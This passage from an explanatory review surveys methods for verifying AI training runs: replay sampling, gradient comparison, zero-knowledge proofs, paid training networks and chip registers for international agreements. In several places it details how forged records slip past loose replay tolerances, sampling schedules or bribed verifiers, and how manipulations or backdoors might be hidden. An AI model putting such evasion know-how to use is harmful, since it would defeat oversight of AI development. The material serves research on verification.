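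| Convolutional network | 0.906 | 4.4% | 5.7% |
| Autoencoder | 0.976 | 0% | 3.7% |

The only dishonest runs SciCheck accepted were partly invented. When a forger had invented 10% of the run, SciCheck accepted it 31% to 47% of the time, depending on the type of model. With ten replays, the formula predicts an acceptance rate of up to 35%. SciCheck accepted 2% to 4% of the runs that were 30% invented and none that were 50% invented.

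Replay alone matched the full system on the simple network and the autoencoder, and did slightly better on the convolutional network, with an F1 score of 0.922. The statistical detectors could not detect invented runs. They rated an invented run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. However, one of them detected runs with corrupted data 98% of the time on the simple network and every time on the autoencoder.

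Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as repeating the run. Most of that time went into the verifier's reference run, which it also used to set the tolerance for replay. The ten replays took less than 1.5 seconds. A full reference run would take too much compute for a large model, but the verifier could set the tolerance by re-running a few segments that it knows were trained honestly.

The trial also showed that a forged run can pass when the tolerance is too loose. Nguyen and colleagues divide the error by the distance the replayed weights moved, so a segment with no training has an error of 1. On the convolutional network, honest replays varied so much that the tolerance was as high as 0.84 for some models. One forger stopped training 35 updates into a 50-update segment. The verifier drew that segment, but its error of 0.58 was below the tolerance of 0.65, so the run passed.

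Sampling has another weakness if the verifier announces the draws after each pass through the data and fixes the total at ten. A prover who has seen all ten then knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding separately for every segment whether to check it, so that earlier draws reveal nothing about later ones. Their forgers didn't try to exploit this weakness or build records specifically to pass replay, although earlier attacks on Jia and colleagues' scheme had built such records.

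### Making different chips agree

The tolerance could be zero if different chips always gave identical weights. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) remove rounding differences between chips by having both parties calculate with extra digits and round each layer's result.

Rounding doesn't remove every difference between chips. If one chip calculates 0.12499 and another 0.12501, rounding to two decimal places gives 0.12 and 0.13. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded whenever a value is close to a rounding boundary, and the auditor rounds the same way. The auditor ignores the record for other values, so the trainer can use it to change only the close cases. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this is too little freedom to plant a chosen backdoor.

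The method produced identical weights on three types of Nvidia chip. Srivastava and colleagues trained an image classifier with 23 million weights from scratch and fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. By their measurements, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 roundings per update.

The main obstacle to using this on large models is the size of the rounding record. For GPT-2, the record took up about 18 to 20 megabytes per update, with only 512 tokens in a batch. An update in the 1,000-segment example would cover 8,000 times as many tokens if passages have 4,096 tokens each. At the same rate, even a model as small as GPT-2 would need about 150 gigabytes of records per update.

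### Settling disputes between two trainers

Exact agreement makes disputes easy to settle. In Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, an auditor repeats the whole run and compares a hash of its checkpoints with the trainer's. If the hashes differ, the two parties search for the point where their runs diverged. In a run of 1,000 segments, they compare checkpoint 500, then 250 or 750, and so on, halving the range each time. After about ten comparisons they find the first segment on which they disagree, and a judge has to re-run only that segment.

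*Verde* (2025) narrows the dispute much further, first to the single update at which two parties diverged, then to a single operation within it, such as one matrix multiplication. The referee calculates that operation to see who was wrong, and so can settle a dispute about a very large run with very little computing power.

Srivastava and colleagues' scheme works if at least one auditor is honest, and *Verde* works if at least one of the competing parties is honest. If everyone colludes, there is no dispute to settle. Both schemes also require someone to repeat the whole run, which at least doubles the total computation. A client could hire two competing companies to train the same model, but a regulator with one per cent of a developer's computing power could not use either scheme for a whole run. The regulator could still use the rounding records to replay individual segments exactly.

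### Comparing gradients instead of weights

Su and colleagues accept that training results differ between chips and try to measure by how much. Their system, OVIG, replays a stretch of training, calculates the gradient of the same batch at the replayed weights and at the reported ones, and compares the two gradients entry by entry. Half of the differences must be below one limit, 90% below a higher limit, and so on for about two dozen percentiles. Before training begins, someone sets these limits by running honest training on a range of chips. Su and colleagues used ten types from Nvidia and AMD, and in most tests of cheating they set the limits at three times the largest differences found in honest training, to leave a margin.

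They prefer gradients because some update rules, such as those that cap the size of each step, can hide a change in the weights. They use many percentiles because a single overall distance can hide a large change to a few entries.

The largest model tested was Qwen3-4B, although the provider trained only about 25 million of its 4 billion weights in the main experiments. OVIG caught every shortcut tested, including leaving out a tenth of each batch and secretly calculating at lower precision. With limits set from the first 100 updates and no added margin, it rejected at most 0.43% of later honest updates. With limits reused from a different dataset and the tripled margin, it rejected up to 1.1%.

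The success of the targeted manipulation that got past the memorisation test depended heavily on what the verifier measured. The attacker tried to change answers that the model had only narrowly got right. When the verifier limited only the distance between weights, the attacker changed none of the chosen Qwen3-4B answers if the replays covered one update, 13% if they covered 100, and all of them if they covered 2,000. The attacker never succeeded against OVIG, even over 2,000 updates. Each replay in the 1,000-segment example covers 100 updates, so a tolerance on weights that allows for ordinary differences between chips may also allow small, targeted manipulations there.

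Su and colleagues estimate 14.3% additional computation if a committee of five checks 5% of a run in stretches of 2,000 updates. They projected this figure for a run of a million updates from timings of individual operations on one graphics card, and it excludes the computation needed to set the limits. The scheme requires a majority of the committee and whoever sets the limits to be honest. It does not cover attacks on the running averages of past gradients.

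### Checking updates while training is under way

With the same amount of computation, a verifier can catch more by checking many single updates instead of a few long segments. Suppose the prover falsifies 500 of the 100,000 updates in the example run, concentrated in five segments. Replaying ten random segments would catch the prover only 5% of the time. Checking 1,000 single updates takes the same computation and would catch the prover more than 99% of the time. But the verifier would need the exact weights before and after any update it might choose, and saving 100,000 checkpoints is impractical for a large model.

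Liu and Sharma's Training Witnesses avoids storing the checkpoints by re-running updates during the run, while the weights are still in memory. A program on the trainer's machine re-runs the sampled updates, records fingerprints of the weights and signs the record. It makes each fingerprint by combining the weights in a fixed set of random proportions and hashing the results. A verifier later checks the signatures and confirms that each update starts where the previous one ended.

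Random proportions make small changes hard to hide, because a cheat would have to coordinate changes to many weights to keep the fingerprint the same. Liu and Sharma tried this on a model with 100 million weights, using an optimiser given the random proportions. Fingerprinting still detected every changed model they tested.

The trainer runs all of this on a machine it controls, so the verifier has to trust that the trainer can't alter or imitate the program that signs the record. Liu and Sharma's security proofs assume cryptography that guarantees this. For speed, the working version instead relies on obfuscation, which makes the program's code very hard to understand or copy. A company might reasonably accept that for a research leaderboard, but a state checking a rival's most important model probably would not, since the rival could spend years reverse-engineering the program.

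The measurements apply to this faster version. On two graphics chips, with models of up to 2 billion weights, the slowdown was at most 19% and memory use rose by at most 11%. These low figures come from runs in which the chips spent much of their time waiting for data from each other, so the program could do some of its work during the waits.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Zero-knowledge proofs, which keep the data and weights secret, could also remove the need to trust a committee, an auditor or a program on the trainer's machine. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) explains that the usual approach is to prove the entire training process, starting from the data and a random seed. Such a proof would rule out undeclared data in that run, because it covers every update.

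Proofs of training have required too much computation to be practical. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) presents Kaizen, a system that proves training one update at a time. According to Srivastava and colleagues, Kaizen took 22 minutes to prove one update on 16 images for an image classifier with 10 million weights. At that rate, 100,000 updates would take more than four years. Their own method took about six seconds per update on a similar task. Baker and colleagues put the overhead of such proofs at about 500,000 times the computation used for training.

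*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes two ways to make proofs more manageable. One folds the proofs of all the updates into a single certificate. That gives the verifier less to check, but the prover still has to prove every update. The other proves only that the model reaches a claimed score on inputs that an auditor chose, and the work this takes doesn't depend on the length of the training. This proves an outcome claim and can't show which data the prover used.

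*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes proving only samples of the calculation. The trainer commits to the intermediate results of every update during training. When an auditor challenges an update, the trainer repeats it on ordinary chips and proves that randomly chosen entries in the results are correct. By the same detection formula, if at least 1% of the entries in a matrix are wrong, checking 4,605 of them has only about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing the error.

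The auditor also attaches a device to the network between the trainer's machines and records hashes of the traffic to show that the committed calculations took place. The auditor has to trust this device as well as the cryptography, and the device can't record traffic between chips inside the same machine.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add 2% to 10% to the trainer's cost for a model with 405 billion weights. Most of that comes from making the training exactly reproducible, which they report adds 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion weights on eight chips. They have not built the complete system, and expect a working demonstration to take about three years. The riskiest step is proving backpropagation, the calculation that produces the gradients, for a network with at least a million weights. They say nobody has done this, presumably meaning in the rounded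 arithmetic that chips use, since Kaizen and similar systems first convert the model to a simpler kind of arithmetic. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, and like random replay, it would usually miss a single false update.

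## Use in paid training networks and in proposed international agreements

In a paid training network, strangers contribute computing power to train a model, and the organisers need to catch participants who claim payment for work they never did. The designers of an international agreement need to catch a state that trained a model and wants to hide how. The participant cheats to save computation, but Shavit points out that a state might willingly spend twice the cost of a run to disguise it.

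### Committing to a model before the test data appear

Paid training networks grew out of cryptocurrencies. On Bitcoin's network, computers called miners race to solve a puzzle whose answer has no other use, and the winner adds the next block of transactions to the ledger and collects a reward. *Energy-recycling Blockchain with Proof-of-Deep-Learning* (Chenli, Li and colleagues, 2019) proposed that miners train neural networks instead.

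The scheme has two phases for each block. In the first, a customer who wants a model publishes training data. Each miner trains a model, puts the model's hash in the header of its proposed block, and sends the header to the computers that maintain the ledger. In the second phase, the customer publishes test data, and each miner submits its model with a claimed accuracy. The ledger's computers test the models in order of claimed accuracy, highest first, and accept the first one whose measured accuracy matches its claim. They ignore any model whose hash did not arrive in the first phase.

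This order keeps miners from benefiting if they train on the test data or copy a competitor's published model, because their hashes would arrive too late. Luck and colleagues' repair for model audits uses the same order. Checking accuracy is also fast, taking an average of 1.96 seconds for a speech-recognition model, while Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes. Miners also had to submit their starting weights and settings so that anyone could repeat the training, but Chenli and colleagues did not measure how long repeating it would take.

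The scheme assumes one customer who colludes with nobody. A dishonest customer could give a favoured miner the test data in advance, and every hash would still match. Even with an honest customer, the winning score will tend to be too high, as the best of many scores on any shared test set tends to be.

In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) object to paying for accuracy because nobody can predict how much computation a given accuracy will take, and a blockchain needs new blocks at a steady rate. They also warn that someone could submit a task they had already solved and collect the reward.

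### Paying for each improvement in the loss

Under Proof-of-Deep-Learning, only one miner's model wins each block, so the other miners earn nothing for their training. In later networks, participants train one shared model. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2025) describes Gauntlet, a payment scheme for such a network on the Bittensor blockchain. Anyone can join the network without approval.

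Training proceeds in rounds, and all participants start each round with the same weights θ. Each trains on some text and uploads a proposed change to the weights, Δ. A computer called the validator scores the proposals, and everyone applies the average of the best ones before the next round. The scoring has five steps.

1. The validator makes quick checks on many participants. The upload must arrive on time and in the right format, and the participant's copy of the model must be up to date. To show this, each participant sends two values from every array of weights. Each weight moves by a fixed amount per round, so the average difference from the validator's copy shows roughly how many updates the participant has missed. The limit is three.
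2. For a few participants, the validator measures the loss on a random batch D of training data before and after applying the change, using a small step size β:

LossScore(Δ, D) = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

3. These scores fluctuate widely between rounds, so the validator keeps only the ranking within each round. It uses the rankings to update a long-term rating for each participant, much as chess federations rate players from their results.
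4. Each participant also has its own assigned batch in every round. The validator computes the LossScore on that batch, compares it with the score on a random one, and updates a running average μ, where γ sets how slowly the average changes:

μ ← γ · μ + (1 − γ) · sign(LossScore(Δ, D_assigned) − LossScore(Δ, D_random))

5. The validator multiplies the rating by μ. Payment is proportional to the square of the amount by which the result exceeds the lowest participant's. Each failed quick check cuts μ by a quarter.

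The loss on random text exposes useless or harmful changes, but it can't expose copying. Participants can read each other's uploads, so one could download a good change and submit it before the deadline, or register twice and upload the same change under both names. The copy would lower the loss on random text exactly as much as the original. The assigned batch is used to catch copying, through what is essentially a memorisation test on a single update. A copyist's assigned batch had no part in producing the change, so the change lowers the loss more on that batch than on the random one only about half the time, and μ stays near zero. If an honest participant's change does better on the assigned batch in 75% of the comparisons, μ settles around 0.5.

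Squaring each account's margin over the lowest score discourages participants from splitting their hardware between several accounts. Two accounts that each have half the margin together earn half as much as one account with the full margin.

Gauntlet tests a claim about the outcome of each update and one weak claim about how it was produced, that the assigned batch was among the training data. Unlike replay, it does not check whether participants followed a prescribed procedure. Lidin and colleagues want participants to depart from the procedure if that produces better updates, for instance by training on more data than the standard program would. Using undeclared data can earn a participant more money. A regulator who cared about what went into the model could not use such a rule.

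The first run trained a model with 1.2 billion weights over 20,000 rounds. The validators compared five participants per round, and the network averaged the changes from the 15 with the highest scores. On three standard benchmarks, the model scored within half a percentage point of one trained conventionally for the same number of steps. In simulations, the rating correctly favoured a participant who trained on twice as much data and penalised one who was three rounds behind. Those simulations did not include participants who copied others, so they are weak evidence of how well the assigned-batch comparison works. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious behaviour may escape the scoring, and that one bad contribution could do damage before the participant's score falls. To limit the damage, they scale all contributions to the same size before averaging.

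*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, much larger run that used Gauntlet to train a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At least 70 participants took part, each expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. On average, 24.4 participants were submitting changes at any time, and the network used changes from 16.9 of them, with a limit of 20. These figures do not show how many of the unused changes came from cheats and how many from participants with faulty hardware or weak updates. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023, which had trained on nearly twice as many tokens. It did worse than Llama on several other tests.

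Another Bittensor network used to give the whole reward to the participant with the best model. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes its replacement, which continually measures each participant's contribution and pays in proportion. Participants hold different parts of one model, so the validator has to work out whose part caused a change in loss.

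### Making cheating unprofitable

Zhao and colleagues describe a scheme that pays for a prescribed computation and checks it by replay. They do not try to catch every cheat, and consider a scheme good enough if cheating loses money on average, which they call incentive security.

The trainer publishes a hash of the weights after each segment, and the verifier re-runs a few randomly chosen segments and checks that the hashes match exactly. The random seed depends on the ledger's latest block and the trainer's identity, so neither a model trained earlier nor a copy of someone else's will pass.

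Suppose the trainer does a share ρ of the segments honestly and makes up the rest for free. Let M be the cost of the full training, R the reward, γR the fine for a trainer who is caught, and Q(ρ) the probability of passing. If no other trainer is competing for the reward, the expected profit is

u(ρ) = [Q(ρ) − γ · (1 − Q(ρ))] · R − ρ · M

If the verifier re-runs α segments, and each re-run of a false segment exposes it with probability κ, then approximately

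Q(ρ) = (1 − κ · (1 − ρ))^α

With κ = 1, a single replay and no fine, the trainer's profit is ρ · (R − M). Honest training is therefore the most profitable choice whenever the reward R exceeds the cost M, even though a trainer who skips 5% of the work passes 95% of the time.

Verifiers can also cheat. If no trainer fakes anything, every check passes, so a verifier can save money by reporting a pass without checking. Once verifiers do this, trainers can fake their work without being caught. Zhao and colleagues prove that if verifiers report only pass or fail, and checking costs anything, no stable arrangement has both sides always acting honestly.

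The proposed remedy is to give verifiers something to find by having the trainer secretly run some segments with one of two alternative seeds and commit to the list. Verifiers earn a bonus for each of these segments they identify correctly and pay a penalty for a wrong answer. However, a trainer can pass off a false segment as one of these and go undetected half the time, which lowers κ to 0.5.

Suppose training costs 100 and the reward is 120, with no fine. The table shows the trainer's expected profit when κ is 0.5.

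| Share of training skipped | 1 replay | 3 replays | 10 replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5% | 22 | 16 | −2 |
| 50% | 40 | 1 | −43 |
| All | 60 | 15 | 0 |

The trainer earns the most by faking every segment if there is one replay, and by training honestly if there are three, although a trainer who skips 5% of the segments still passes three replays 93% of the time. Three replays cover 0.3% of the run's 1,000 segments. Catching that trainer with 95% probability would take about 60, even if replay never missed a false segment. A fine equal to the reward would make honesty the most profitable choice with one replay, but the trainer would have to deposit the money beforehand. If two of five verifiers are bribed to collude with the trainer, κ falls to 1/8 by Zhao and colleagues' figures, and the verifiers in this example would need 14 replays instead of three.

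This calculation leaves out competition between trainers, where skipping work also helps a trainer finish first. In Zhao and colleagues' theorem for competition without fines, the number of replays grows logarithmically with the number of segments.

The argument depends on the cheat's motive. A state that falsifies 5% of a record to hide forbidden data has already paid for the training and isn't cheating to save money. It compares the value of the forbidden model with the penalty for being caught. If three replays catch it 7% of the time, the penalty has to be nearly 13 times the model's value to deter it. Sixty reliable replays reduce the required penalty to about a twentieth of the model's value, but only if the state needs to falsify 5% of the segments. If one false segment is enough, the 60 replays catch it 6% of the time and the penalty has to be about 16 times the model's value.

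*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* applies the same reasoning to states. A state that wants to stay in an agreement while secretly breaking it has to avoid detection every time, so a verifier can combine several imperfect checks. But this reasoning works only if being caught would seriously harm the state, which cryptography can't ensure.

### Matching chips to declared records

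Everything so far assumes the verifier knows a run took place. Shavit's 2023 design starts with the chips because a state could otherwise conceal an entire run.

Built-in software on each chip copies the part of the model in its memory and records a hash of the copy. It does this at random moments so that the owner can't swap in harmless weights beforehand. Inspectors later choose chips at random from an international register, check them for tampering and read the hashes. For every hash, the owner must produce a training record that leads to weights containing the copied part. The verifier tests the record, partly by replay, and then checks whether the run it describes broke any rules. Failure to produce a convincing record for a hash is also a sign of guilt.

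In one of Shavit's examples, an owner has 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a forbidden run takes about 10²⁵ operations. Finishing the run in 30 days would take about 3,800 chips working at full speed. Each chip records a hash every ten days on average, so 95% of the chips used would contain evidence by the end. A chip chosen at random from all 100,000 would then have a 3.6% chance of containing evidence, and about 63 inspections a month would have a 90% chance of finding such a chip. For a worldwide stock of ten million faster chips, Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors would be needed, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

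The register is feasible because few factories make advanced chips. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen in 2023. The register would not cover consumer graphics cards, and many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. The built-in software also can't reliably distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt.

Shavit argues that verifiers have an advantage because the owner has to produce its training record without knowing which tests they will use, so they can build up a secret collection of tests. This would deter some cheating even if each test had known weaknesses, but it would not prove that a record is honest. Shavit expects secure tests of training records to take a long time to develop.

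### Constraints on a replayed record

A record can pass replay and still be false, so Baker and colleagues list further conditions it would have to meet. The last column gives examples of fakes that each condition makes harder to produce.

| Constraint | What the verifier checks | Fakes it obstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | A seed fixes the starting weights and data order | Convenient starts, data made to fit |
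| Computation | Declared work accounts for the prover's chip time | Fakes that take a lot of computation to build |
| Intermediate results | Activations, gradients and optimiser states also match | False updates that end near the right weights |
| Logged values | Replay reproduces values recorded by chips or network monitors | Records of a different run |
| Time and order | Results appeared in the right order and at the right times | Records made in advance or afterwards |
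| Usual patterns | Distances, memorisation, scaling of the loss and variety of gradients look normal | Joined runs, invented checkpoints |
| Sensitivity | Changing the data, weights or algorithm has the expected effect | Code that does not do what it appears to do |
| Origin | A model in large-scale use has a declared training history | Use of a secretly trained model |
| Data and code | The code has the structure of gradient descent and the data look ordinary | Finished weights hidden in the data |

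The limit on computation changes the problem most, because if the verifier can account for nearly all of the prover's chips, even a state willing to spend heavily on a fake has little computing power left to build one.

Several checks on this list are based on loss. The memorisation test and the fit to scaling laws both belong to the usual patterns. Baker and colleagues also suggest running an existing model on the declared data. An unusually high loss would justify a closer look, although it might only mean that the prover used an unfamiliar kind of text.

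Baker and colleagues note that it isn't clear which combination of these constraints would be enough, and that experiments have tested only a few of the constraints.

### Models that nobody declared

Loss-based checks work only on declared models. If a state keeps a model secret, the verifier has no weights on which to measure a loss and no declared batches to compare with held-out ones. Passing results on 20 declared models therefore don't show whether the state has trained another in secret. Shavit makes the same point about companies, which could publish hashed records of some training runs and still have models they haven't disclosed.

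Evidence of an undeclared model has to come from other sources. Baker and colleagues propose estimating how much computation a data centre did, from power use or from the hours its chips were active, and comparing that with the declared work. This is difficult because chips may use anywhere from under 1% to about 90% of their capacity. Suppose 10,000 H100s run for 90 days at 45% of their peak speed, but the prover declares only enough work to fill that time at 40%. The remaining 11% of the time, or 100,000 chip-days, is enough to train GPT-3 about 12 times.

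A state could also account for the missing chip time by declaring runs that never happened. Like a dishonest participant in a paid network, it would be claiming work it had not done, but its aim would be to conceal what the chips were really doing. Replay and the memorisation test can expose the invented runs, but they still can't identify the model the chips were really used for.

None of these methods work on hidden data centres. For those, Baker and colleagues rely on tracking chips from the factory onward, and on intelligence agencies, staff interviews and whistleblowers.

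### Who sees the weights and data

Confidentiality is barely an issue in Gauntlet's network, because every participant has the current weights and the training text is public. A company or state would refuse to be this open about its best model, but the memorisation test and replay require both the checkpoints and the data.

Shavit proposes a small cluster of computers that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside. The prover first gives the verifier only hashes of the data and weights. It later loads the originals into the cluster, which checks that they match the hashes, runs the agreed tests and reports the results. In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier supplies and operates the machines, so that it can trust the results, while the prover controls what leaves the building. If the cluster reports only pass or fail for each test, 1,000 tests reveal at most 1,000 bits,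 compared with about 26 billion bits in the weights of a model the size of Open-1B.

The cluster must also protect the verifier's secrets, such as its held-out test passages. This secrecy makes it harder to protect the prover, because a prover who knows exactly which tests will run can more easily check that the output contains nothing else. The verifier may also need the same type of chip as the prover to reproduce the prover's results, which carries the risk that the manufacturer built in a way to falsify them.

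*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping a committed record of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. As in *A system overview*, the verifier receives only hashes and can later have a random sample of the original data checked in a secure facility. Optical splitters give the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the prover can confirm that no secrets are leaking, and neither side has to trust the other's processors. By the same formula as for replay, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of exposing a prover who misreported 0.1% of the records.

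The design mainly covers models answering customers' questions rather than training. It aims to stop the results of secret work from leaving the building, but doesn't directly prevent the work itself. To check a training run, a verifier would need monitors on the connections between machines inside the data centre, as in *A system overview*, and would still have to work out how to replay what the monitors recorded.

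### Feasible designs and untested systems

Much of the case for feasibility comes from the people designing these systems. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, and think states could eventually have six largely independent ways of checking compliance. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration of their device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. *A system overview* describes equipment intended to fit existing data centres, use parts already on the market and cost less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors.

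Many of the reasons for caution come from the people who made these proposals. Baker and colleagues write that many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested", and they expect that a determined state could get around the technical ones until research has advanced considerably. Shavit describes his proposal as a high-level design that depends on unsolved problems. *A system overview* is a draft and includes a request for security experts to point out its mistakes. One of its open questions is how to tell a violation from a malfunction, since a faulty memory chip can also produce a hash that doesn't match.

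Zhao and colleagues are more pessimistic about the underlying tests. Like Fang and colleagues, they think a provably secure and efficient check will require a better theory of deep learning. They could turn to incentives because their scheme is not designed for states, and the cheaters it addresses are motivated by money.

The paid networks have used loss-based scoring with real participants and real payments, which is good evidence that it can keep a large, open training run on course. Those participants had little to gain from hiding what they trained on, so the networks are weak evidence that the method would work in an agreement between states.

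Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be ready soonest because they need no new technology. How well they would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are, and AI may reduce the number of people needed to train a model.
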